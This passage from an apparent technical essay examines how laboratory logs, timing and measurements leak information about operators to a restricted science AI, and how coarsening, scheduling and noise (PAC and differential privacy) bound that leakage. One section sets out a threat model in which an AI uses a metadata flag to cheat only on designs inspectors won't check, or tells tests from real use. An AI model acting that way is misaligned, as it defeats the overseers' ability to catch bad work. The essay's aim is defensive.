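However, shuffling separates each flag from its scientific result, and readers need that link to know which results to distrust. A compromise is to release separate counts for each procedure. If the laboratory ran 100 procedures 100 times each, it would release 100 sets of six counts. Each set can leak at most 26.5 bits, so the limit rises to about 2,650 bits, which is about a tenth of the limit for the full log and 45 times the limit for a single set of counts.

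### When a certified bound is useful

If one of 20 operators made all 10,000 runs, identifying that person takes only 4.32 bits. The log could therefore identify them completely within either the 66-bit bound or the 31-bit limit.

The same bound is informative when the secret is larger. Suppose the designer wants to protect ten traits of each of the 20 operators, and each trait has 32 equally likely levels. The 200 traits have an entropy of 1,000 bits, so a log that leaks at most 66 bits leaves at least 934 bits of uncertainty on average. Nobody could reconstruct the whole set of traits from the log. But 66 bits is enough to specify 13 of the traits completely, and the bound doesn't show which ones.

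A certified bound on mutual information is therefore useful only if it is lower than the secret's entropy. For example, the eight hourly averages in the pooled log of timings took at most 40 bits to describe. A bound of 66 bits gives them no protection, and a bound of 31 bits rules out learning all eight exactly only if their entropy is close to 40 bits. Similarly, a guessing bound of L bits limits the observer's chance of success to 2ᴸ times the original chance, which is no limit if the result is 1 or more.

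The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so going from 10,000 to a million runs raises it only from 66 to 100 bits. Adding columns raises it more. If the log also recorded which of four instruments the operator used, each record would have 24 possible values and the bound for 10,000 runs would be 306 bits.

### Coarser clocks

Reducing the precision of timestamps lowers K, but *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, by Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, shows that a coarser clock can leak more. In the paper's example, a program finishes after 2 units of time with one secret and after 3 with another. A clock that ticks every 2 units reads 2 in both cases and reveals nothing. A clock that ticks every 3 units reads 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, which reveals the secret.

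The coarser clock leaks more here because it ticks between the two events and the finer clock doesn't. Vasilikos and colleagues proved that this can't happen in a system without randomness if the new interval is a multiple of the old one. Every tick of the coarser clock is then also a tick of the finer one, so anyone could calculate the coarse reading from the fine one. By the data-processing inequality, the same holds when durations vary randomly. Changing a log from 15-minute to 60-minute steps therefore can't increase the leakage, but changing it to 20-minute steps could.

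An observer may also recover the precision that rounding removed. In one method that Vasilikos and colleagues analyse, the observer runs steps of known length after the event of interest. A clock that ticks every 10 units can't distinguish a duration of 8 from one of 9. But if nine steps of 19 units each follow, the clock reads 170 at the end in the first case and 180 in the second.

Laboratory automation could have the same effect by accident. In the earlier example of 12 samples that run one after another for 35 minutes each, suppose the operator starts the first at 14:10 and the laboratory rounds every start time down to the hour. The first entry shows only that the operator was there between 14:00 and 15:00. But the fourth run starts at 15:55 and is recorded as 15:00, so the first must have started before 14:15. The eleventh starts at 20:00 and is recorded as 20:00, so the first can't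 have started before 14:10. An observer who knows the length of the runs can therefore work out when the operator started the first one to within five minutes. The laboratory can prevent this by rounding only the first start time and calculating the others from the rounded value.

Repeated measurements under different conditions can also undo the benefit of coarse categories. In *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels*, Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi (2019) studied a program whose running time depended on both a secret number and a public one. Someone who timed it with many public numbers could sort the 1,023 possible secrets into ten groups, revealing 2.7 of the secret's 10 bits. They then applied bucketing, which delays each output until one of a few permitted times. Only two running times remained, but the public number at which the program switched between them still depended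 on the secret. An observer could still distinguish seven groups, so the leakage fell only to 2.4 bits.

Their own method adds delays so that, for any given public number, the program takes the same time for every secret in a group. It left two groups and a leakage of 0.3 bits, but made the program 43 percent slower. A laboratory that records only whether a step took more or less than 40 minutes might have the same problem, because if the operator repeats the step with ten sample sizes, the size at which the entry changes indicates how fast that person works.

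Cryptographers deal with this problem partly through blinding, which randomises each input so that an attacker can't control what the computer processes. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves that blinding and bucketing together preserve a standard kind of security for public-key encryption despite timing attacks. Blinding has no easy equivalent in a laboratory, because a scientific record has to state which procedure produced the result.

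### Releasing results on a schedule

A system that receives results while a laboratory is working can learn from when they arrive, even if the files contain no timestamps. Predictive mitigation limits this leak. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, introduced the method for computer systems, and it works as follows:

1. A program called a mitigator sets a schedule that predicts when each output will be ready.
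2. If an output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the scheduled time.
3. If an output isn't ready in time, the mitigator records a miss and switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling the interval between releases.
4. The new schedule stays in force until the next miss.

An observer who knows these rules can predict every release time except for the misses. With M outputs, each miss can occur at any of M points or not at all, so it reveals at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Doubling the interval keeps the number of misses small because the schedule soon becomes slow enough for almost any output.

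Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, extended the method to services that answer requests from many users. *Poster* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers), a summary of that work, gives the limits. For one type of request, the leakage after time T is at most

log₂(M + 1) · (log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits

If no request takes longer than a known maximum, that maximum replaces T, so the second factor is constant and the leakage grows only with the logarithm of the number of requests. The schedule may use only public information, such as the type of each request and when it arrived. If the secret affects these, they are a separate leak. Doychev notes that the method is designed for a stronger opponent than most, someone inside the system who is trying to send information out. In a laboratory, the limit would therefore hold even if an operator deliberately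 timed their work to send a signal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a web page that takes 49 requests to load. When they divided the requests into seven types with partly separate schedules, the page took about 30 percent longer to load and the limit on leakage was 850 bits for 100,000 requests. With only two types, loading took almost three times as long as normal. With a separate type for each of the 49 requests, the delay was again about 30 percent, but their formula gives a limit of roughly 5,000 bits.

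Releasing results in batches would be more practical for a laboratory than scheduling them one at a time. Suppose the laboratory plans to release 10,000 results in 50 weekly batches of 200. If fewer than 200 results are ready when a batch is due, the laboratory releases nothing and doubles the interval between batches. If it can guarantee 200 new results in any eight weeks, the interval can double at most three times, from one week to eight. The release times then leak at most 3 · log₂ 51, or 17 bits, about everything that happened in the laboratory. Building up a reserve of results before the first release would make missed batches rarer, and if no batch is missed, the release times reveal nothing.

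Starting with an eight-week interval would guarantee zero leakage, but the 50 batches would take almost eight years. Accepting up to 17 bits of leakage could cut this to one year. Doychev describes a similar trade-off in cryptography, where a countermeasure that leaks a little is sometimes better than one that leaks nothing, because it is faster and no less secure.

The limit of 17 bits covers only the release times. The laboratory must also remove the original timestamps from the files, including dates in file names, and shuffle the results within each batch. A single missed release may still be revealing in a small laboratory, for example if everyone knows who was ill that month. A developer who trains a system on a finished archive does not need a schedule, because delivering all the files at once reveals nothing about when people worked.

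### From operator to instrument to log

An operator's behaviour often reaches the log indirectly, as when the operator prepares a sample, the sample affects the instrument, and the instrument triggers an error flag. If each stage affects only the next, the data-processing inequality limits the total leakage to that of the least revealing stage. Makur and Singh, whose bound for networks of records gave a limit for the two flags after bad mixing, also show how to combine the stages.

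The method uses the Doeblin coefficient, which measures the overlap between the rows of a channel table. The designer calculates it by adding up the smallest entry in each column. If the overlap between operators is 0.9, the stage behaves as if a random process that ignored the operator produced the outcome nine times in ten. In those cases, nothing later in the chain can reveal who the operator was.

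Suppose the overlap is 0.9 for the stage from operator to sample and 0.8 for the stage from sample to instrument. Information about the operator can then pass both stages in at most 0.1 · 0.2, or 2 percent, of runs. A yes/no flag could otherwise double an observer's chance of a correct guess, a limit of 1 bit per run. Here the flag depends on the operator in at most 2 percent of runs, so it can raise that chance by a factor of at most 1.02, which lowers the limit to 0.029 bits per run.

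Unlike the number of possible values, the overlaps depend on people and equipment, so the designer has to estimate or control them. They help most when the secret changes with every run. For 10,000 flags, adding up the limits gives 286 bits instead of 10,000. But if the flags are identically distributed given the secret, counting how many are set gives a limit of 13 bits without knowing the overlaps.

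A log usually also contains information that bypasses the instrument. For example, a clock records the shift directly, however much the operators' samples have in common. Makur and Singh's bound can handle such branches by removing one variable from the network at a time. It improves on simple addition only if the combined overlap is above zero, which requires at least one outcome that is possible for every operator. If day and evening staff never swap, no shift is possible for every operator, so the overlap is zero and the bound is no better than simple addition.

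Makur and Singh's proof for branching networks also requires the second-largest entries in the columns of the relevant tables to add up to no more than 1. A laboratory where many operators have similar habits may not meet this condition, because the largest entries always add up to at least 1 and the second-largest are nearly as large. They proved a broader condition for tables with four rows and left larger tables to future work.

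### What the science loses

Coarser records can make the scientific results less accurate. Many instruments drift, which means that their readings change gradually as parts age or get dirty, and analysts use timestamps to correct for this. Suppose an instrument's readings fall by 0.5 percent a day and each measurement also has a random error of 2 percent. If the record gives only the week or the month, the analyst can correct the average for that period but not the drift within it:

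| Time label kept | Most that one label can reveal over a year | Typical drift left uncorrected | Measurements needed, compared with exact times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8.5 bits | 0.14 percent | About the same |
| Week | 5.7 bits | 1.0 percent | 1.3 times as many |
| 30-day month | 3.6 bits | 4.3 percent | 5.7 times as many |

These figures assume that the laboratory spreads its experiments randomly over each period. If it tests one compound at the start of every month and another at the end, the drift will look like a difference between the compounds, and extra measurements won't help.

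Samples processed together often share small errors, called batch effects, from the same reagents, temperature or calibration. Correcting for these errors requires knowing which samples belong together. Shuffling the records can also hide carry-over, where traces of one sample contaminate the next.

The laboratory could use the exact times to correct for drift and batch effects itself, then release only the corrected results. This may also reduce leakage. If one person works in each session, subtracting the session's average removes that person's consistent bias, much as Stavarache and colleagues' adjustment did with pipetting. But it also removes real differences between samples if the laboratory tested different kinds in different sessions. The laboratory would need to keep the original times in a separate file so that the correction can be redone if a developer later finds a mistake in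 it.

Another option is to replace dates with random batch numbers. A system could then correct for batch effects without learning when anyone worked, but it couldn't model drift from one batch to the next. The numbers would also show which runs probably had the same operator, which would make that person easier to identify.

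## Limiting leakage with added noise

Scientific measurements usually need many possible values to be useful, so recording them coarsely is rarely suitable. A laboratory can instead add random noise to the measurements, which hides small differences between operators. Because the designer chooses the noise distribution, they can prove an upper limit on how much the measurements still reveal about those differences.

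### How PAC privacy sets the noise

PAC privacy, short for "probably approximately correct" privacy, is a method for deciding how much noise to add. Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, introduced it for any calculation that someone can run repeatedly, even if nobody can analyse how it works. A designer would use it as follows:

1. Define the secret and the probability of each of its possible values, and choose a budget B, the most mutual information that the release may give about the secret.
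2. Draw many possible secrets and calculate what the laboratory would release for each one.
3. Measure how much these simulated releases vary.
4. Add bell-curve noise to the real release, in proportion to that variation.
5. Convert the budget into a limit on any observer's chance of success.

If the release is a single number whose variance across possible secrets is V, and the noise has variance w, then

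leakage ≤ ½ ln(1 + V/w) ≤ V/(2w)

The first inequality comes from the same entropy argument that converts a share of variance into bits. Setting w to V/(2B) therefore keeps the leakage within the budget. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits).

The method needs a random secret. If the data contain no suitable randomness, Xiao and Devadas (2025), in *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization*, suggest creating some by using a random part of the data. Suppose the average times of 20 operators for one step have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The laboratory picks ten operators at random and publishes their average time, and the secret is which ten it picked. Across all possible selections, the published average has a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds. A budget of 1/4 nat then requires noise with a variance of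 5/(2 · 0.25) = 10, or a standard deviation of 3.2 seconds.

To convert the budget, let q be an observer's best chance of success without the release and p the chance with it. Xiao and Devadas proved that

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ B

The left side is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The observer calculates the guess from the release, so by the data-processing inequality the left side can't exceed the budget.

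| Budget in nats | In bits | Highest success rate for a 50-50 guess | Highest success rate for naming one of 20 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.36 | 84 percent | 26 percent |
| 0.069 | 0.1 | 68 percent | 15 percent |
| 1/128 | 0.011 | 56 percent | 8 percent |
| 1/1,024 | 0.0014 | 52 percent | 6 percent |

The published figures differ in one place. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), on a version of PAC privacy for databases, gives limits of about 84 percent for a budget of 1/4 nat and 53 percent for 1/128 nat. The second figure appears to be a slip, because the paper's own formula gives 56 percent. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives 54.4 percent for a budget half as large. A limit of 53 percent requires a budget of about 1/555 nat, and so more than four times the noise variance needed for 1/128 nat.

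The limit is weak for guesses that start out very unlikely. With a budget of 0.1 bits, the chance that a one-in-a-million guess is correct could in principle rise to almost 0.9 percent. Smith's two programs showed the same weakness of mutual information.

The noise may also be larger than necessary. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, proved that the formula is exact only if the noisy release follows a bell curve. For example, a secret with two equally likely values can never leak more than 0.69 nats, but the formula's result keeps rising as the releases for those two values move further apart. When the designer can try only some of the possible secrets, the estimated variance may be wrong, so the limit holds only with a stated level of confidence. According to *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization*, a designer who runs fewer simulations has to accept more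 noise or less confidence.

Noise is harder to add to release times. Noise drawn from the usual bell curve would move some releases later and others earlier, and a laboratory can delay a result but can't release it before it exists.

### Noise for 10,000 measurements

Suppose one operator makes 10,000 measurements, and differences between operators' average biases account for 5 percent of the variance. The other 95 percent is residual variation, independent from one measurement to the next. Without added noise, the measurements would reveal 4.5 bits about the operator's bias. The designer wants to reduce this to 0.1 bits.

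One option is to add separate, independent noise with variance v to every measurement. Let the original total variance be 1, so that the operator variance is 0.05 and the residual variance is 0.95. As before, only the average of the measurements matters for the bias, and its random error has a variance of (0.95 + v)/10,000. The limit therefore requires

½ log₂[1 + 10,000 · 0.05/(0.95 + v)] ≤ 0.1

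Doubling both sides and removing the logarithm gives 500/(0.95 + v) ≤ 2^0.2 − 1, which is 0.1487. The noise variance v must then be at least 3,362, or about 3,500 times the residual variance. Every measurement needs this much noise because averaging removes nearly all of it. The results would be close to worthless for comparing samples, because the 10,000 noisy measurements would be about as informative as three of the originals.

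The other option is to draw one random offset for the operator, with variance w, and add the same number to every measurement. Averaging doesn't remove a constant. However many measurements the observer has, they reveal at most the sum of the bias and the offset, so the requirement is

½ log₂(1 + 0.05/w) ≤ 0.1

This gives w ≥ 0.05/0.1487 = 0.336, which is about 6.7 times the operator variance. The simpler rule w = V/(2B) gives 7.2 times the operator variance. In both cases, the number of records no longer matters.

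The offset doesn't affect comparisons within one operator's work, because subtracting one measurement from another cancels it. It does make comparisons between operators less precise, raising the variance of the operators' averages from 0.05 to 0.386. If one person measured all the samples of one compound and another person measured all the samples of a second, the difference between the compounds would be much harder to see. The laboratory can avoid this by having every operator measure both compounds.

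The constant offset also needs weaker assumptions. The operators' biases can follow any distribution with the stated variance, and the residual variation can follow any distribution that doesn't depend on the bias or the offset. If the observer knows all 20 operators' averages, the same limit applies to what the measurements reveal about identity through those averages. That observer could name the right person at most 15 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance.

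The limit of 0.1 bits applies to one operator's bias. If 20 operators share the work and the designer wants to limit the total leakage about their biases to 0.1 bits, each bias may leak only 0.005 bits. Each offset then needs a variance about 144 times the operator variance.

The laboratory needs to reuse the same offset for each operator. If it released ten large batches of one operator's measurements with a new offset for each batch, an observer could average the batches to reduce the effect of the offsets, and the leakage would rise to 0.66 bits. A copy of even a few measurements without the offset would also help the observer estimate the offset and subtract it.

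Subtracting the operator's average works better than adding a random offset when nobody needs the absolute level of the measurements, because it removes the bias without adding noise. The offset is worth the added noise when the rough level matters, for instance because different operators handled different samples. For a bias proportional to the result, such as a habit of pipetting 1 percent too little, the laboratory would multiply every result by a random factor instead of adding an offset.

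With either the constant offset or subtraction, an observer can still measure how steady the operator is, how quickly they tire, and how differently they handle two procedures. Someone who built a human model from these measurements would learn as much about these habits as before.

### When later requests depend on earlier answers

A laboratory might answer an AI system's requests for particular statistics instead of releasing its archive. If the requests are fixed in advance and each answer has its own independent noise, the designer can add up the budgets for the answers, as with conditionally independent records. Adding them up can fail when the system chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers.

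Suppose the secret is which of 20 operators made a set of records, and earlier answers have ruled out everyone except A and B. The system then requests a statistic that would be 10 if A made the records, −10 if B did and 0 for anyone else. Across all 20 operators, the statistic's variance is 10, so the laboratory adds noise with a variance of 500 to meet a budget of 0.01 nats. But across the two remaining candidates, the statistic's variance is 100, so the answer reveals about 0.09 nats, nine times the budget.

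According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier solution from Xiao's 2024 doctoral thesis gave the laboratory two options, both with drawbacks. It could add enough noise to protect against every possible state of the observer's knowledge, but lose the advantage of matching the noise to the variation that actually occurs. Or it could add less noise and accept a limit on leakage that may grow with the square of the number of answers, so that ten times as many answers could allow a hundred times the leakage.

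The growth is quadratic because the limit rises more with each answer. Suppose one answer leaks at most b nats to an observer who has seen nothing else, and at most b′ nats to any observer. If the limit on the total so far is B, the next answer raises it by b + b′ · √(2B). Once B reaches about half a nat, the thesis's other limit, b′ per answer, is lower, and growth becomes linear. But by then the limit allows a 50-50 guess to succeed 95 percent of the time.

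Zhu and colleagues proved that a different procedure keeps the growth linear throughout. After every answer, the laboratory updates the probability of each possible secret, as a perfectly informed observer would. It then uses the new probabilities to calculate the variance of the next answer and how much noise to add. In the example with A and B, the noise variance would rise from 500 to 5,000. Each answer then leaks no more than its budget to an observer who has all the earlier ones, so by the chain rule the total leakage is at most the sum of the budgets.

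They tested this on programs that classify images, text and tables. In one test, they divided a standard set of 50,000 small training images into 128 overlapping halves and trained a model on each. The secret was which of the 128 models was answering. With a limit of 2⁻³² nats per answer, a million answers leak at most 0.00023 nats. Someone who starts with a 50 percent chance of correctly guessing whether a given image was in the training half would then have at most a 51.08 percent chance. The noisy answers were correct 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.8 percent without noise. Accuracy stayed this high because the models usually agreed, and an answer that is the same for every possible secret needs no noise.

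These limits can be far above what an actual attack achieves. When Zhu and colleagues raised the budget to 2⁻²⁰ nats per answer, the limit on an attacker's success rate after a million answers was 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Yet an attacker who knew the whole system and drew the best possible conclusion from the answers was right only 52.5 percent of the time. This attacker sent randomly chosen images, and better-chosen requests might reveal more.

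The procedure suits an archive better than a working laboratory. To calculate the noise, the laboratory must know what the answer would be for every possible secret. It can work out these answers for statistics on stored records, but if the system requests a new experiment, nobody knows what result each of the other operators would have produced. The proof also assumes that the system has no other source of information about the secret, such as a staff roster.

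### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a release. A method of releasing results is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets that differ only in one operator's data, the probability of any set of results from one data set is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, plus δ. A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

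This guarantee holds for every possible data set and for any observer, including one who knows everybody else's data. PAC privacy, by contrast, requires the secret to come from a specified distribution, and its limit covers observers who know that distribution but nothing more about the secret. If an observer knows more, the designer has to recalculate both the original chance of success and the leakage for that observer.

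Differential privacy gives the stronger guarantee but usually requires more noise. It matches the noise to the largest change in the output that one person's data could cause, which is very hard to calculate for complicated programs. Xiao and Devadas compared this worst-case noise with noise based on simulation, using the average of about 30,000 small images chosen at random from 60,000. For the same limit on mutual information, the worst-case noise was 63 times as large.

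With either method, the designer must decide what counts as one person's data. If the protected unit is a single run, an operator with 500 runs has much less protection than an operator with one. Battiston and colleagues' software lets the user choose a table of people as the unit and declare which other tables refer to them. In an example from DuckDB's *Automatic query privatization using the PAC Privacy framework*, the unit is a customer, linked to their orders and the items in each order. A laboratory could link runs, samples and error flags to an operator in the same way.

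Protecting each operator with either method does not by itself hide a pattern across operators. Suppose 10,000 operators each contribute the difference between their average time for a step in the last hour of a shift and in the first. All times lie between 40 and 80 seconds, so each difference lies between −40 and 40. Replacing one operator can change the overall average by at most 80/10,000, or 0.008 seconds. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. An observer who starts with even odds that a particular operator contributed, then sees the published average, can guess correctly at most 52.5 percent of the time. But if operators slow down by three seconds on average, the slowdown will still be visible in the published average.

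The guarantee for one operator implies only a very loose limit on the information leaked about all 10,000. Replacing them one at a time could multiply the probability of a result by up to e^0.1 at each step, or up to e^1,000 in total. This limits the information about the whole group to 1,000 nats, or about 1,443 bits. By comparison, the eight hourly averages that described a slowdown in the pooled log took at most 40 bits.

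PAC privacy leaves the slowdown visible for a related reason. If the secret is which half of the operators contributed, every half shows nearly the same slowdown, so the release varies little and needs little noise. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models trained on overlapping halves of a text collection. Its method adds no noise when all the models choose the same next word. At one budget, an observer couldn't tell whether a planted test string was in the training data of the model in use, but the system produced the string about as often.

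A designer can use PAC privacy to protect the slowdown by treating it as the secret. If the slowdown's size has a standard deviation of three seconds under the prior, limiting the leak to 0.1 bits requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7.8 seconds. Here too the laboratory must draw the noise once and reuse it, because an observer could average out noise that was redrawn each time. The noisy data would be nearly useless for planning shifts, but a chemist who only wanted to compare yields might not mind.

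### What a certificate has to state

A figure such as "0.1 bits" means little without the assumptions behind it. A designer who issues a certificate for a set of records should state at least five things. For the constant offset, they would be:

| What to state | Constant offset for one operator | What would break or change the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The operator's average bias | The observer wants to know how steady or tired the operator is |
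| Prior | Any distribution of biases with the stated variance | Twice that variance raises the limit to 0.19 bits |
| Number of releases | Any number of measurements, all with the same offset | Ten large batches with new offsets raise it to 0.66 bits |
| Dependence | The offset is independent of everything else, and the residual variation doesn't depend on the bias | Operators with larger biases also have more variable results |
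| Channels covered | The measured values only | The files also contain names, start times or uncorrected values |

For a series of answers to an AI system, the number of releases would be the largest number of answers the laboratory will ever give. The statement about dependence would cover whether the system can choose its requests after seeing earlier answers. If the designer estimated the noise by simulation, the certificate also needs a confidence level. It should always give the unit of the budget, bits or nats.

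Limits for separate channels don't always add up to a limit for all of them, as the example of start times and a staff roster showed. A limit based on the number of possible records is safer to add, because it holds whatever else the observer knows. Suppose the laboratory releases the 10,000 measurements with a constant offset, along with the total number of error flags. The total has 10,001 possible values, so it adds at most 13.3 bits to the 0.1 bits from the measurements. The certified bound for the release is then 13.4 bits, almost all of it from the error total, which has no added noise.

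## Whether a small number of bits makes a system safe

A limit of 13.4 bits on what 10,000 measurements and an error total reveal about an operator sounds low. But it takes an argument with at least four premises to conclude that a restricted science AI trained on such records would be safe:

1. The limit covers every channel through which information about people reaches the system.
2. Every bit matters equally, so a small total can do only a little harm.
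3. Information that is present in the data is information the system can use.
4. A system that starts out ignorant of people stays ignorant.

If all four were true, a system that received few bits about people could not model them well enough to be dangerous. None is true unconditionally, but a designer could defend a weaker version of each.

### Premise 1: the limit covers every channel

Even when metadata leaks very little, the scientific content may identify who made it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from plasmids, small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes into cells. Building one involves many choices of parts and assembly methods, and each laboratory tends to repeat its choices.

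Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on plasmids from Addgene, a non-profit repository. Using only the DNA sequence, the network identified the correct laboratory out of 827 for 48 percent of plasmids outside its training data, compared with 0.12 percent by chance. Most plasmids had no single telltale sequence, so the network relied on combinations of choices that were each common on their own. These signatures can be hard to remove. In one plasmid, it took an average of 316 random mutations, affecting about 9 percent of the sequence, before the network no longer predicted the correct laboratory.

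In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) trained a network that attributed plasmids correctly 70.1 percent of the time, choosing among 1,314 categories. The network received each plasmid's sequence and six simple characteristics, such as growth temperature. They kept plasmids known to derive from one another on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the network couldn't succeed just by recognising a close relative. A simpler program distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84 percent of the time.

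An open competition then used the same collection. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) report in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* that the best of 299 teams was right 81.9 percent of the time, and that averaging the predictions of the four prizewinners raised this to 83.1 percent.

Fano's inequality converts these accuracies into lower limits on leakage, but the conversion depends on how evenly the plasmids are spread across laboratories. Nielsen and Voigt tested three plasmids from each laboratory, so it is correct to treat each laboratory as equally likely in their test. The later collection was very uneven. Chung reports in *Genetic Engineering Attribution*, a guide for competitors, that the largest category contained 13.1 percent of the training plasmids and the next two 4.3 and 4.2 percent, while half of the categories had 15 plasmids or fewer. These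 figures imply an entropy of roughly 8.2 bits, compared with 10.4 if all categories were equally common.

| Test | Accuracy | Bits needed to identify the laboratory | Least that one plasmid reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 network | 48 percent | 9.7 | 3.7 bits |
| 2020 network | 70.1 percent | About 8.2 | 4.2 bits |
| Best competition team | 81.9 percent | About 8.2 | 5.6 bits |
| Four prizewinners combined | 83.1 percent | About 8.2 | 5.8 bits |

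Assuming equally common categories would have inflated the last three results to 6.4, 7.8 and 8.0 bits. The figures in the table may still be too low. Crook and colleagues give the largest category a share of only 7.5 percent. If that describes the test plasmids, they were spread more evenly across categories than the training data and revealed more bits than the table shows.

A defender of the premise can reply that knowing which laboratory built a plasmid reveals little about how anyone thinks, just as recognising the facility that processed a plague culture revealed little about its staff. A designer can also limit only what the metadata adds to the results, since a system meant to study DNA has to receive the sequences. But that limit does not support the claim that the system has little information about people, because the results might already reveal a great deal about them.

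### Premise 2: every bit matters equally

Suppose inspectors check half of a system's designs, chosen at random. If the system passes off a bad design as a good one, they have an even chance of catching it. But if a one-bit flag in the data shows whether they will check each design, the system can limit its cheating to the designs they won't check.

Whether a situation is a test or real use is a similar fact. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now distinguish the two more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Laboratory metadata could make this easier. For example, if real experiments carry an operator's name and simulated ones leave the field blank, a model could tell them apart from that field alone.

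By contrast, thousands of bits can be nearly useless for manipulation. The 11,351 plasmids in the competition's final test revealed about 64,000 bits (5.6 bits each) about which laboratories had built them, but none of that information shows when an inspector is likely to be careless.

The best reply is to use maximal leakage, which covers every gain function and so allows for the most valuable bits. If the maximal leakage is L bits, the chance of any successful guess rises by a factor of at most 2ᴸ. What this guarantees depends on how much the system would need to know:

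- A plan that works only if the system correctly guesses 40 independent yes/no facts about its overseers, each equally likely to be true or false, has about a one in a trillion chance. A leak of 10 bits raises this to at most about one in a billion.
- A plan that depends on one such fact has a 50 percent chance. A leak of 1 bit can raise this to 100 percent, while a leak of 0.1 bits can raise it only to 53.6 percent.

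A small total number of leaked bits protects well against plans that need detailed knowledge, but not against plans that depend on a single fact. Real manipulation probably falls in between, since a plan can often work despite a few wrong guesses. A designer who worries about one fact, such as whether anyone will check a design, needs a separate limit for that fact, well below one bit.

### Premise 3: information present is information the system can use

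Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, but real systems have limited computing power. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption. An encrypted text may contain all the information in the original, but an observer who can't break the encryption can't use that information until the text is decrypted.

Researchers call the part that a limited observer can exploit usable information. As *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) explains, the calculation starts with a family V of predictors, such as all the models of a certain type. For a secret S and record R, the usable information is

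I_V(R→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|R)

H_V(S) is the lowest average logarithmic loss (the score used for Centaur) that any predictor in the family can achieve without the record, and H_V(S|R) is the lowest with the record. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier example, one operator starts runs only on even minutes and the other only on odd minutes, so the start time contains one bit about which operator started the run. A predictor that can only split times at a single point, into earlier and later, gets almost none of that bit. If someone adds a column showing whether the minute is even, the same predictor gets all of it.

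Processing can therefore increase usable information, although under the data-processing inequality it can never increase mutual information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes this point about limited observers in general, so a designer shouldn't certify records as safe just because one particular model can't interpret them. The plasmid results show how quickly such a certificate could become outdated. Between the 2020 network and the competition, demonstrated leakage from the same collection rose from 4.2 to 5.6 bits per plasmid. Not every good method needed much computing power. The third-placed team's program took about 40 minutes on an ordinary processor, and its ten best guesses included the right laboratory at least 93 percent of the time.

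Usable information also measures how well the best predictor in a family can do, and that predictor may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems with the same one bit of usable information, one of which always classifies correctly while the other is wrong half the time.

A limit that ignores computing power avoids these problems because it never underestimates what a real system can do. If an observer with unlimited computing power could name the operator at most 15 percent of the time, no real system can do better on average with the same records. The limit may greatly overstate what current systems can do, but better algorithms won't exceed it.

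A small number of bits makes a system safe only if the limit covers all the information the system has. Suppose a system holds a large encrypted archive about human behaviour, and a metadata field contains the 128-bit key. Measured by mutual information, the key adds almost nothing, because an observer with unlimited computing power could have decrypted the archive without it. A real system couldn't read any of the archive until it had the key, and then could read all of it. A limit on what the metadata adds to the results would count almost none of this change, whereas a limit on the total would have counted the archive from the start.

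A deeper objection is that a system can learn a lot by computation alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at board games by playing against itself, without any human data. In Shannon's theory, working out the consequences of known rules creates no information, yet AlphaZero clearly learned something. A science system might similarly work out how any rational agent would bargain, bluff or hide its plans. What it learned this way would count as zero bits towards a limit on its data.

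In the discussion after his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said that he did not mean mutual information to be the final test of whether a system models people, and that the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody had yet defined. Donald Hobson replied that ordinary mutual information was good enough because human psychology depends a good deal on chance. That is a reasonable answer for facts peculiar to humans, such as which errors they tend to overlook, since no system could derive these from mathematics alone. It doesn't help with facts about agents in general, which Garrabrant also considered dangerous to reason about, though less so.

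Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that may be more relevant here. It is based on the shortest total description of the data that combines a program that runs within a fixed time with the details the program can't predict. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the length of the remaining details is the time-bounded entropy. A log of randomly assigned badge numbers would have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because it has no pattern to learn. In the pooled timings, the tendency to slow down late in a shift would count towards epiplexity. However, epiplexity does not distinguish patterns in people from patterns in molecules, and it changes with the observer's computing power, so a figure for today's systems would not be a certified bound for later ones.

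### Premise 4: a system that starts out ignorant stays ignorant

Most of the evidence on whether ignorance lasts comes from language models whose developers removed a subject from the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge by filtering out tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. This damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents did. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount about medicine.

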